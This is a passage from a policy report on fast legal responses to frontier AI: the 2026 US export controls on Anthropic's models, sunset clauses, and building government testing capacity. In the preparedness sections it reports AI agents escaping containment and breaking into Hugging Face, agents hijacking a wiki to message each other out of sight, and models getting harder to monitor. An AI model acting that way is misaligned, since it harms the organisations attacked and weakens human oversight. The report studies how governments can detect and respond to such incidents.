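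Nobody can observe what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed online, so the case can't show whether the order prevented an attack. It also can't show how often officials would be wrong if they used such a power regularly. Estimating that would require a record of many warnings, including those they decided not to act on.

### A quick response or an arbitrary one

Supporters of the order can point out that the government acted three days after the release, first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily (by its own account), and lifted the controls after 18 days. A legislature would probably not have scheduled even a hearing in that time. After the episode, Anthropic also had a stronger filter and closer arrangements for government testing. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) accepts that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern but says it may also have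 been disproportionate.

Critics object to the order's secrecy. According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the threat. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts that the public could read the letter only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Critics also object that few people had to agree to it. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal approval and that no interagency review was required. Critics also think the Commerce Department stretched a law about exports to cover remote use of a model, and one of Anthropic's customers has made that argument in court.

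The order applied to a single company. The official who spoke to Axios said that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. That amounts to a general rule, but an anonymous remark to a reporter gives other developers little to rely on. They took notice anyway, and on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the officially voluntary testing process in the president's executive order of 2 June.

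Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Sacks denied that the dispute had any connection with the June order. But the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the same administration, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

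The available evidence doesn't settle whether officials acted out of fear or vindictiveness. A secret order against one company looks much the same from outside in either case, so even a well-founded order would have attracted suspicion. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had judged them all by one standard. If the department had answered such questions publicly when it issued the order, outsiders could have judged its motives better.

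### How the controls ended

The order was to stay in force until BIS changed or cancelled it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic could apply for a licence but chose to negotiate. Its senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday.

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5. The permission extended to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed under the controls, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

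The third letter withdrew the controls on 30 June. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments by Anthropic that the letter referred to: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In its announcement, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to share information about serious bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

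It isn't clear which of these changes persuaded the officials, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) notes. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. In September he told Axios that the administration trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026). That sounds more like a judgement of the company's cooperation than of its models' safety.

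The controls ended quickly, but nothing in the procedure ensured that they would. Anthropic was preparing to go public and could send senior engineers across the country within two days. The government also had a reason to settle, since a long ban might have damaged confidence in American AI. A smaller developer with less to offer might have waited much longer.

### A published control as an alternative

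The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered this case, because users had found a way to misuse Fable 5 and the bill mostly excludes misuse until it has caused serious harm. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) argues that the United States needs proportionate remedies for such problems and a standard process for evaluating them.

Existing export law already offers a more transparent option than a private letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control under category 0Y521, a temporary place on the control list for items that don't yet have a permanent entry. BIS would describe the technical features that concern it, and every developer could check whether its models had them. BIS can also act quickly this way. When it used the category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images,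 the control took effect on the day of publication, and the public could comment afterwards. These controls lapse after a year unless BIS extends them or gives the item a permanent entry.

Writing a sound technical description of a dangerous AI model would still take more than a day, and publishing too much about a safeguard's weakness could help attackers. BIS could use a private letter for the first few days, then publish a control if the restriction has to last. Congress could require this by making such letters expire after, say, 14 days. In the June case, the department would then have had to publish a general rule by 26 June or let the restrictions on both models end.

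## Making AI rules temporary through sunset clauses

A legislature can use a sunset clause to set an expiry date for a whole AI law, as well as for an emergency order. Supporters want them for AI because legislators can't foresee how models will develop, and a temporary law limits the harm a mistake can do.

### Why a temporary law is easier to pass

Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that legislatures should rely more on temporary statutes when they respond to newly recognised risks. At that stage nobody knows how serious the risk is or which duties would reduce it. A permanent law may turn out to be useless, and repealing it can be as hard as passing it was. To keep a temporary law, its supporters must win a new vote once everyone knows more.

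Suppose a duty costs developers 10 units a year. It prevents 30 units of harm a year if a certain danger is real, and none otherwise. A legislator thinks there is a 25% chance that the danger is real. Over 12 years, a permanent duty costs 120 units and prevents an expected 90, so the legislator votes no. With a three-year sunset, the duty costs 30 units and prevents an expected 22.5, a net loss of 7.5. If legislators know by then whether the danger is real, and renew the duty only if it is, the next nine years bring an expected gain of 0.25 × 9 × (30 − 10) = 45. The expected total is a gain of 37.5, so the legislator votes yes.

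That gain depends on legislators using the evidence to decide whether to renew the duty at the end of the three years. If they renew it regardless of the evidence, the expected result is a loss of 30, the same as for a permanent law. If they fail to renew it in half the cases where the danger is real, the gain shrinks from 37.5 to 15.

Ranchordás (2015) argues in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society, which makes them more dependable in the long run. This responds to the common objection that companies can't plan around a law that may disappear. For technologies that regulators can't predict, Ranchordás suggests either temporary rules with systematic reviews or "sunrise clauses", which announce safety requirements in advance so that developers can prepare. A standby rule is a sunrise clause that takes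 effect when a measurement reaches a set level.

Ranchordás also supports experimental legislation, which tries out a rule for a limited time, often on a limited group, and evaluates the results. The EU's AI Act similarly provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. In other cases, Ranchordás would have regulators wait until they know more about a product. But waiting is risky when AI capability grows eightfold in a year.

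### Three designs and their use in AI bills

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June, is the clearest example of a sunset in AI legislation. It would give CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, a statutory basis for only three years. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the draft's independent audits of large developers and its ban on state laws that regulate AI development (preemption) would also end after three years unless Congress renewed them.

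In July the same sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its preemption clause has no end date. Instead, the bill requires the Commerce Department to review its rules on developers' safety frameworks every year and the thresholds for coverage at least every two years.

| Design | AI example | What happens if legislators do nothing |
|---|---|---|
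| Expiry of a law or its main parts | Audits, CAISI and preemption in the June draft | The audits and CAISI end, and states regain their powers |
| Expiry of a delegated or emergency power | The Commission's power over the EU threshold, granted for five years at a time | The power renews automatically |
| Mandatory review without expiry | Threshold reviews in the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 | The law stays in force |

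When a safety duty is due to expire, its supporters have to find a majority to renew it, while the expiry of preemption puts that burden on the companies that benefit from it. A review puts little pressure on anyone, because officials can conclude that nothing needs to change. Their power to make changes may also be too narrow to fix the problems they find. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, would let the department do both, in case algorithms become more efficient.

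Some time limits are too long to have much effect on AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) recounts that Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. A trend that doubles every four months would double 30 times in ten years, which is roughly a billionfold growth. Nobody can sensibly extrapolate the trend that far, but legislators still couldn't have known what they would have been forbidding states to regulate.

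### Effects on response time

A sunset clause can speed up the legal response only by persuading hesitant legislators to vote for a law earlier. If a bill passes a year sooner as a result, the duty takes effect three doublings earlier.

The June draft offers only weak evidence that sunset clauses win people over. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing its preemption clause, despite the three-year limit. The sponsors responded by narrowing the range of state laws the clause would block, and they also dropped the time limit. Critics of the draft then praised the new bill, so the clause's scope seems to have mattered more to them than its duration. They may also have expected Congress to renew the temporary clause.

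A sunset clause also doesn't ensure that legislators will have time to vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

A sunset clause can slow regulation later on. Opponents need a majority to repeal a permanent law, but they can end an expiring one just by delaying its renewal. Its requirements then lapse even if the danger hasn't changed, and legislators have to pass them again.

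### The lapse of an American cybersecurity law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shows how a law with broad support can lapse under a sunset clause. The Act protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust cases when they share information about cyber threats. Congress set it to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. Renewal had looked likely a few months earlier but stalled, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). The federal government then shut down for lack of funding, and the Act lapsed.

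Congress restored the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 on 12 November, six weeks after it lapsed, in the bill that reopened the government. That extension ran only to 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. The Act lapsed again for a few days, until a spending bill signed on 3 February extended it to 30 September. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) reports that this extension was retroactive to the original expiry date. In September the House approved another extension, to 11 December 2026, according to Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026).

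The deadlines didn't lead to the fresh decision that supporters of sunsets hope for. The February extension changed only the expiry date, Inside Privacy notes. Congress had a broader proposal in the June draft, which would have amended the Act to cover AI-related threats and extended it to 2035. The White House also wanted a ten-year renewal, but some members of Congress resisted. After several short extensions, companies found it hard to know whether they could rely on the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

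Computer Weekly reports that the first lapse probably had a limited effect on data sharing. The Act protects voluntary sharing, so companies could continue at their own legal risk. But if a duty to test AI models lapsed, a developer could release an untested model during the gap, and a retroactive renewal couldn't undo the release.

### Votes under the British Coronavirus Act

Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in March of that year, within a week of its introduction. Its sunset clause set most of its temporary powers to end after two years, and the House of Commons also had to vote every six months on whether to keep them.

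MPs voted to keep the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and agreed without a formal count in October 2021. They could only accept or reject the powers as a whole, and the first debate lasted 90 minutes. In May 2020, prosecutors had reported that all 44 charges they had reviewed under the Act were wrong. Those charges used a power over people who might be infectious, which MPs still kept in the first two votes. The votes didn't decide England's lockdown rules, because ministers had made those under a 1984 public health law.

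The end date was more effective than the votes. Ministers gave up some powers early, and most of the rest expired on schedule in March 2022. A few, including some on courts and sick pay, lasted another six months. By then the government no longer wanted most of the powers, so the Act doesn't show whether a sunset can end a power that ministers still want. Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny* treats good reviews as central to effective sunsets in emergency laws. In the British case, a separate vote on each power would have let MPs act on the prosecutors' findings.

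### How often legislatures simply renew

Legislatures renew many temporary laws repeatedly. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015. Kysar (2011) argues that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers the better information or greater flexibility that supporters expect.

The broadest figures on sunset laws come from American states. In the late 1970s, many states adopted laws that would abolish agencies unless legislators renewed them. A 1982 survey by Common Cause, a group that had campaigned for these laws, found that states had abolished about one in five of the roughly 1,500 agencies reviewed. Many of the abolished agencies were small licensing boards, so the rate for important agencies was probably lower. About a third of the states that adopted such laws later repealed or suspended them, partly because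 the reviews took so much work.

Programmes can also outlive their end dates, because Congress can usually keep funding them after their funding authorisations expire. In 2024 it provided about $500 billion for activities with expired authorisations, according to the Congressional Budget Office. A private company's legal duty, by contrast, ends when the provision that imposes it expires.

Temporary laws are renewed at a high rate, so a legislator who votes for a temporary AI law should expect it to last much longer than its first term. Sunsets may still be useful, because some laws deserve renewal and an approaching deadline can lead to improvements.

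### Choosing the length

The maximum length of a sunset period depends on how fast AI improves. If legislators want to reconsider a law before AI capability has grown more than eightfold, the period can't exceed three doubling times, which is 12 months at the recent pace and less than 20 months even at the slower long-run pace.

| Sunset period | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 6.5 months |
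|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 2 years | 64-fold | 13-fold |
| 3 years | 512-fold | 46-fold |
| 5 years | about 33,000-fold | about 600-fold |

The sunset period also can't be too short, because developers need time to comply, regulators to gather evidence and legislators to pass a renewal. Under the June draft, large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks, and twice-yearly audits would start after a year. If Congress wanted a year of audit results and then took a year to pass a renewal, the process would take the full three years. If the renewal took two years, Congress would have to start work on it before it had any results.

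European experience suggests that even three years may be too short. In May 2023 the European Commission asked standards bodies to write the technical standards for high-risk AI. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), they missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026, 41 months after the request. A three-year law passed on the day of the request would have expired before companies had any standard to follow.

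A short sunset period also makes compliance more expensive. If a security system costs 30 units and lasts six years, it costs 5 units a year under a permanent law. If the law expires after three years and the company has no other use for the system, it costs 10 units a year. Companies that expect the law to lapse may put off buying the system.

If AI capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. Legislators who want to reconsider a law after eightfold growth, but need three years to do so properly, therefore can't choose one expiry period that meets both limits. One period would work only if capability doubled no more than once a year. Legislators can instead give different parts of the law different timetables. An agency could review thresholds and test methods every six or 12 months, with the power to change them, while the main duties expire after five years.

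The expiry date should also avoid the end of the budget year, when a dispute about government funding can stall other legislation. The law could extend the duties once, for six months, if a renewal bill had already passed committee. That would reduce the risk of an accidental lapse but still force a decision.

The body that tests models shouldn't expire at the same time as the duties, because legislators need its evidence to decide whether to renew them. The June draft would have ended CAISI after three years, just when Congress would have needed its assessment of the audits. Cato likewise worries that the draft would build a large oversight system and then let it wind down soon after.

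## Building staff, information and practice in advance

Legal powers save little time if nobody in government can tell that a model has become dangerous, judge how serious the danger is, or check that a company has obeyed. An agency that controls a threshold needs staff who can measure models, a standby rule needs a testing institute, and an emergency order needs officials who can interpret a company's evidence within hours.

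Assembling these people and systems is slow. Suppose a government needs 18 months to recruit specialists, clear them to see secret information and build a secure place to test models. If it starts only when a dangerous capability appears, and the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every four months, that length will be about 23 times greater by the time the team is ready.

### The case for preparing before choosing the rules

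In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026), both of the Institute for Law & AI, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They start from four premises: AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did may arrive within ten years; nobody knows what it will be able to do; a technology with major military uses will need some government oversight; and the institutions for that oversight take years to build.

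If all four are true, a government that waits for clear evidence will start too late, while one that writes detailed rules now will probably target the wrong dangers. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Staff and information are useful whichever dangers appear.

They would spend almost without limit on this preparation, even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money. Suppose a testing body costs $200 million a year, or $2 billion over ten years. With a 5% chance that the country will need it, the body pays for itself if it would then prevent $40 billion of damage, which is small next to the cost of a pandemic. This supports a large budget but not an unlimited one, because extra money buys less once the body has hired the specialists willing to join.

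The strategy's weakness is that a well-informed government without legal powers still has to pass a law before it can act. Winter and Bullock partly deal with this by supporting if-then rules and letting agencies define which models a law covers. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, because a government could use them to punish political enemies.

### Six kinds of preparation

| Preparation | What it involves | Steps it mainly shortens |
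|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Developers tell a regulator when a model causes serious harm or escapes control | Noticing |
| Pre-release access | Government testers examine a model before the public can use it | Noticing, and complying if developers fix problems early |
| In-house evaluation | The regulator's own staff run tests and interpret the results | Noticing, deciding and checking |
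| Secure communication | Agencies and companies can exchange secret or commercially sensitive information | Noticing and deciding |
| Written response plans | Officials agree beforehand who decides, on what evidence and under which law | Deciding and giving legal force |
| Exercises | Officials and companies practise using the plans | Deciding and complying |

Incident reporting is the most widespread of these in law. California's SB 53 gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). But developers can only report incidents they have noticed. OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI didn't detect the breach for days,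 according to *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (OECD, 2026). Reporting it sooner would have required better monitoring inside the company rather than a shorter legal deadline.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", a phrase open to interpretation. After OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026 and used it to message each other, OpenAI filed a report with the Commission. A Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving it but wouldn't say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. It's also debatable which incidents count. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty should extend to cybersecurity breaches, as it does in the EU's code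 of practice, although the code isn't binding and the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems rather than models.

Employees can sometimes warn a government before their employer does. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Winter and Bullock note that EU law generally protects these people only if they report a breach of EU law. SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover reports of serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law.

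Regular reports can also help a government anticipate advances in AI. Under the EU's code, developers define at least one tier of risk that their models haven't yet reached and estimate when their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. In the United States, the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

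### Testing models before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which developers let the government test new models. Testers can find a dangerous capability before a model is released, which gives the government more time to respond and doesn't require a new rule. But the order doesn't oblige developers who take part to wait for the results before releasing a model.

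In practice, the export controls on Anthropic ten days later, and the Commerce Department's hint that it could use such tools again, give developers reasons to cooperate. The arrangement therefore relies partly on a threat, which can produce cooperation quickly. But companies can't look up what they must do to avoid a penalty, as they could if Congress had written the duty into law.

Testing a model before release also doesn't guarantee that officials will agree about it later. The government had helped test Fable 5 and still restricted it three days after release. A written agreement on which results would delay a release and who would decide would have made the tests more useful to both sides.

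The EU now has a binding alternative, under which the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and require its developer to provide access. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026. They cover the technical means of access, the choice of independent experts and the procedure before a fine. Settling these points in advance means the Commission does not have to negotiate them during an investigation.

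### Who does the work

The EU's AI Office had more than 140 staff before its enforcement powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, gave these figures in reply to a member of the European Parliament, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). At the end of July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. That is about one person for each of the 33 models above the EU's threshold on Epoch AI's incomplete list.

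The Commission also gets outside advice from the scientific panel, which can separately issue qualified alerts. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 60 experts, most of them academics, who serve renewable two-year terms. Their fields include cyber attacks, model evaluation and the measurement of computing power. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about models that had escaped control, whether people can still monitor newer models, and AI that improves itself.

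A panel like this gives the Commission specialists it might not be able to hire, but they have other jobs and can't run a full testing programme. The panel can also include no more than three nationals of any country, which limits the choice of experts. Winter and Bullock want the EU to resist similar pressure for national balance when it hires permanent staff.

Britain has invested more than the United States in this kind of work. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for the American institute that later became CAISI. Winter and Bullock estimate that Britain spends roughly ten times as much as the United States, and they think even Britain spends far too little.

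Funding alone won't fill the posts, because private pay for AI specialists can be many times a government salary and American public hiring is slow. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private experts that the government could call on in an emergency. This would save recruiting time, but members would need security clearance beforehand. They would also need conflict-of-interest rules, since many would work for the companies under investigation.

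### The Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The EU's response to the incidents of summer 2026 is an early test of this capacity. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and the Commission first used them in the week of 26 August.

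The EU sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Many of the requests were about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

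The Commission didn't name the recipients in August, and Virkkunen said it hadn't written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some. By 12 October she had confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the requests to these two companies were made in October. A binding request therefore came about six and a half weeks after the first day of the Hugging Face breach if OpenAI was in the August group, and up to three months after it if not.

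Part of that delay was legal, since the Commission couldn't send a binding request before August, and the rest depended on staff. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient before sending its requests. To judge this, officials had to know what a complete account of such an incident should contain.

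Uuk reports that in November the Commission was asking both companies follow-up questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In early December it was still assessing the replies, although Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

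Nearly five months had passed since the breach, long enough for the task horizon to more than double. The American government took about a day to act against Anthropic in June, but it acted on much less evidence, and the EU was gathering facts about an attack that had already ended. Still, the Commission's questions were basic enough that it could have prepared most of them before August. With a standard questionnaire for escapes and break-ins, it could have written to both companies in the first week.

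More staff wouldn't remove the legal doubt about these cases. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption applies because both incidents happened during testing, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk.

### Plans for when a model escapes control

A response plan needs a rule for when an incident becomes an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for this. It also found that governments lacked a shared view of which warning signs mattered, and that they relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking.

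The RAND study recommends that governments agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, track computing resources and consider making incident reports mandatory. It also recommends that developers write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare containment measures that work quickly. Ordinary defences such as firewalls may not be enough. Early detection is the most valuable part of the plan because containment may fail if the AI has already gained control of many resources.

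Apollo Research offers a way to sort incidents by seriousness. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed the literature and placed 12 scenarios on two scales: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop. They distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation:** the event causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and the damage is below the level that US agencies use to mark a national-level event.
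- **Bounded loss of control:** the event causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** the event is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

On this scale, the Hugging Face breach was probably a deviation. The boundaries between degrees are deliberately rough, so they couldn't serve directly as a legal test, but officials could still set a different response for each degree. That would help them avoid treating every escaped agent as a catastrophe.

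Governments can also act on the playbook before researchers can predict which models will misbehave. It covers where an organisation uses an AI system, what the system can access and what it has permission to do. For example, a power company might let an agent read equipment logs but not operate switches. Stix and colleagues combine these limits with monitoring and emergency plans that are easy to carry out. Stix sits on the Commission's scientific panel, so the EU has direct access to this expertise.

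China has gone further in placing AI within its general emergency system. Zhang and colleagues report that the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidelines from September 2025 sort incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery.

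Zhang and colleagues compared these rules with Western laws and with companies' if-then commitments, and found that the commitments fit the prevention and early-warning phases. They want Chinese regulators to require such policies and tests for catastrophic risks. China's rules, they say, now deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, so a detailed plan doesn't by itself mean that a country is ready for a loss of control.

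### What exercises can reveal

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, an early American proposal, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for gaps in the federal government's defences by writing plausible scenarios for three threats and listing how the government could detect and respond to each. The threats were an AI that escapes control, foreign theft of a model, and a public model whose users bypass its safeguards to develop biological weapons.

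In the first story, worried employees at an AI company don't know whom to contact in government. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommended a hotline staffed by people who understand AI emergencies, regular interviews with developers' employees, and inspectors based inside the companies. They also recommended a dedicated emergency unit, written plans with set triggers, and regular drills. The hotline seems sensible in light of the June 2026 case, in which Amazon's warning about Fable 5 went to White House officials and the Treasury Secretary rather than directly to a team of model testers.

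Stories like these can help officials notice a missing phone number, but officials have to practise to learn how long a real response would take. In June 2024 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, held the federal government's first exercise with industry on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts from agencies and companies spent four hours working through an imagined incident. CISA held a second exercise in September and used the lessons to write a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about such incidents.

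This was a useful result, but a more demanding exercise would time each step. Officials could start with an anonymous report that an agent is spreading, then measure how long it takes to reach the developer, confirm the report, find the right legal power and get a signature. The developer would have to show on a test system that it can cut off one customer without disconnecting the others. The government could then fix any delays, such as needing nine hours to find the right lawyer, before a real emergency.

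Governments also have to act on what they learn. In 2016, Britain's Exercise Cygnus tested the response to a flu pandemic with more than 900 participants. It showed that the country's plans and resources couldn't cope with a severe pandemic, and led to 22 recommendations. By June 2020, several months into the Covid pandemic, the government had completed eight of them. A legislature could guard against such delays by requiring the government to publish a list of unfinished recommendations, with sensitive details removed.

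### Does capacity depend on companies' goodwill?

Critics object that expert staff can achieve little if companies are free to refuse them access. Europe had this problem before August 2026. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that regulators still depended on such offers. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic turned down a meeting about its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Anthropic did offer the agency access to Mythos, but the company could choose whether and when to do so.

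Relying on a company's goodwill can also affect what testers are willing to say. A tester that needs the company's permission to test its next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. It may also accept conditions on what it can publish, as METR did with Anthropic.

The objection is right about access, but capacity is still valuable. Regulators can get some information without a developer's consent, including from employees, victims of attacks and tests of models already on sale. Legal powers also don't replace expertise. The AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and an open letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for instance on computing power and test results. Without that capacity, a company could answer every binding request on time and still mislead the Commission.

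Governments can gain staff, information and practice without first agreeing on every safety rule. A short law could require developers to report serious incidents, answer questions and give official testers access, with penalties for refusal. These duties cost far less than rebuilding a security system, and they would give legislators better evidence on whether stricter rules are needed.

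## The case for leaving decisions to ordinary legislation

A government can have expert staff and good information about AI and still leave the main decisions to its legislature. Sceptics of faster mechanisms prefer this, arguing that legislators answer to voters, that statutes let companies plan ahead, that slower decisions rest on better evidence, and that updating a rule quickly doesn't help if it regulates the wrong thing.

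### Who should make the choice

Any AI safety rule divides burdens and risks among people. A strict rule may delay useful products and favour companies that can afford many lawyers, while a weak one leaves the risk with people who may never use AI, such as patients in a hospital whose network an AI agent attacks. No test can settle how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a given risk, so sceptics want elected politicians to decide in public. Congressman Steve Cohen makes a similar argument about American emergency powers in general, saying in *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) that presidents can use them "without any meaningful political check, time limit, or public rationale".

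Ordinary legislation also gives more people a say in the result. Legislators can amend a bill, whereas the European Parliament can only accept or block a delegated act. Small developers and hospitals can give evidence to a committee, but officials in a hurry hear mainly from people who already know how to reach them. Before the June 2026 order against Anthropic, for example, senior American officials heard from Amazon and at least five other companies within about a day.

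Supporters of fast mechanisms can reply that not acting is also a decision. Legislators don't have to vote for a fixed compute threshold to cover more companies each year, or for the public to bear the risk when models gain a dangerous skill that no rule addresses. If a bill never reaches the floor, voters can't easily hold anyone responsible.

Legislators can also set a rule's purpose, duties and penalties in advance and leave only limited adjustments to an agency. For example, a statute could let the agency move a threshold up to tenfold in either direction and require a new law for anything beyond that. If the threshold had to keep pace with training runs, the agency would use up this range in about a year and a half. A hundredfold range would last about three years, giving legislators time to pass a bill.

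This works well for thresholds but less well for emergency powers. Nobody can describe a future emergency precisely, so the framework has to leave officials considerable discretion.

### Rules that companies can plan around

Companies commit money to training runs and data centres long before they earn anything from them. Suppose a project costs $100 million and will bring in $130 million if the company can sell the result. With a 10% chance that officials block it, the expected revenue is $117 million and the project goes ahead. With a 25% chance, the expected revenue is $97.5 million and the company drops a project that officials would probably have allowed. Even a power that officials rarely use can be costly if companies can't tell when it applies.

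Bertuzzi sees the EU's compute threshold as an early test of how compatible adaptable rules are with legal predictability. The EU's legislators chose predictability when they replaced the Commission's proposed trigger for the high-risk rules with fixed dates.

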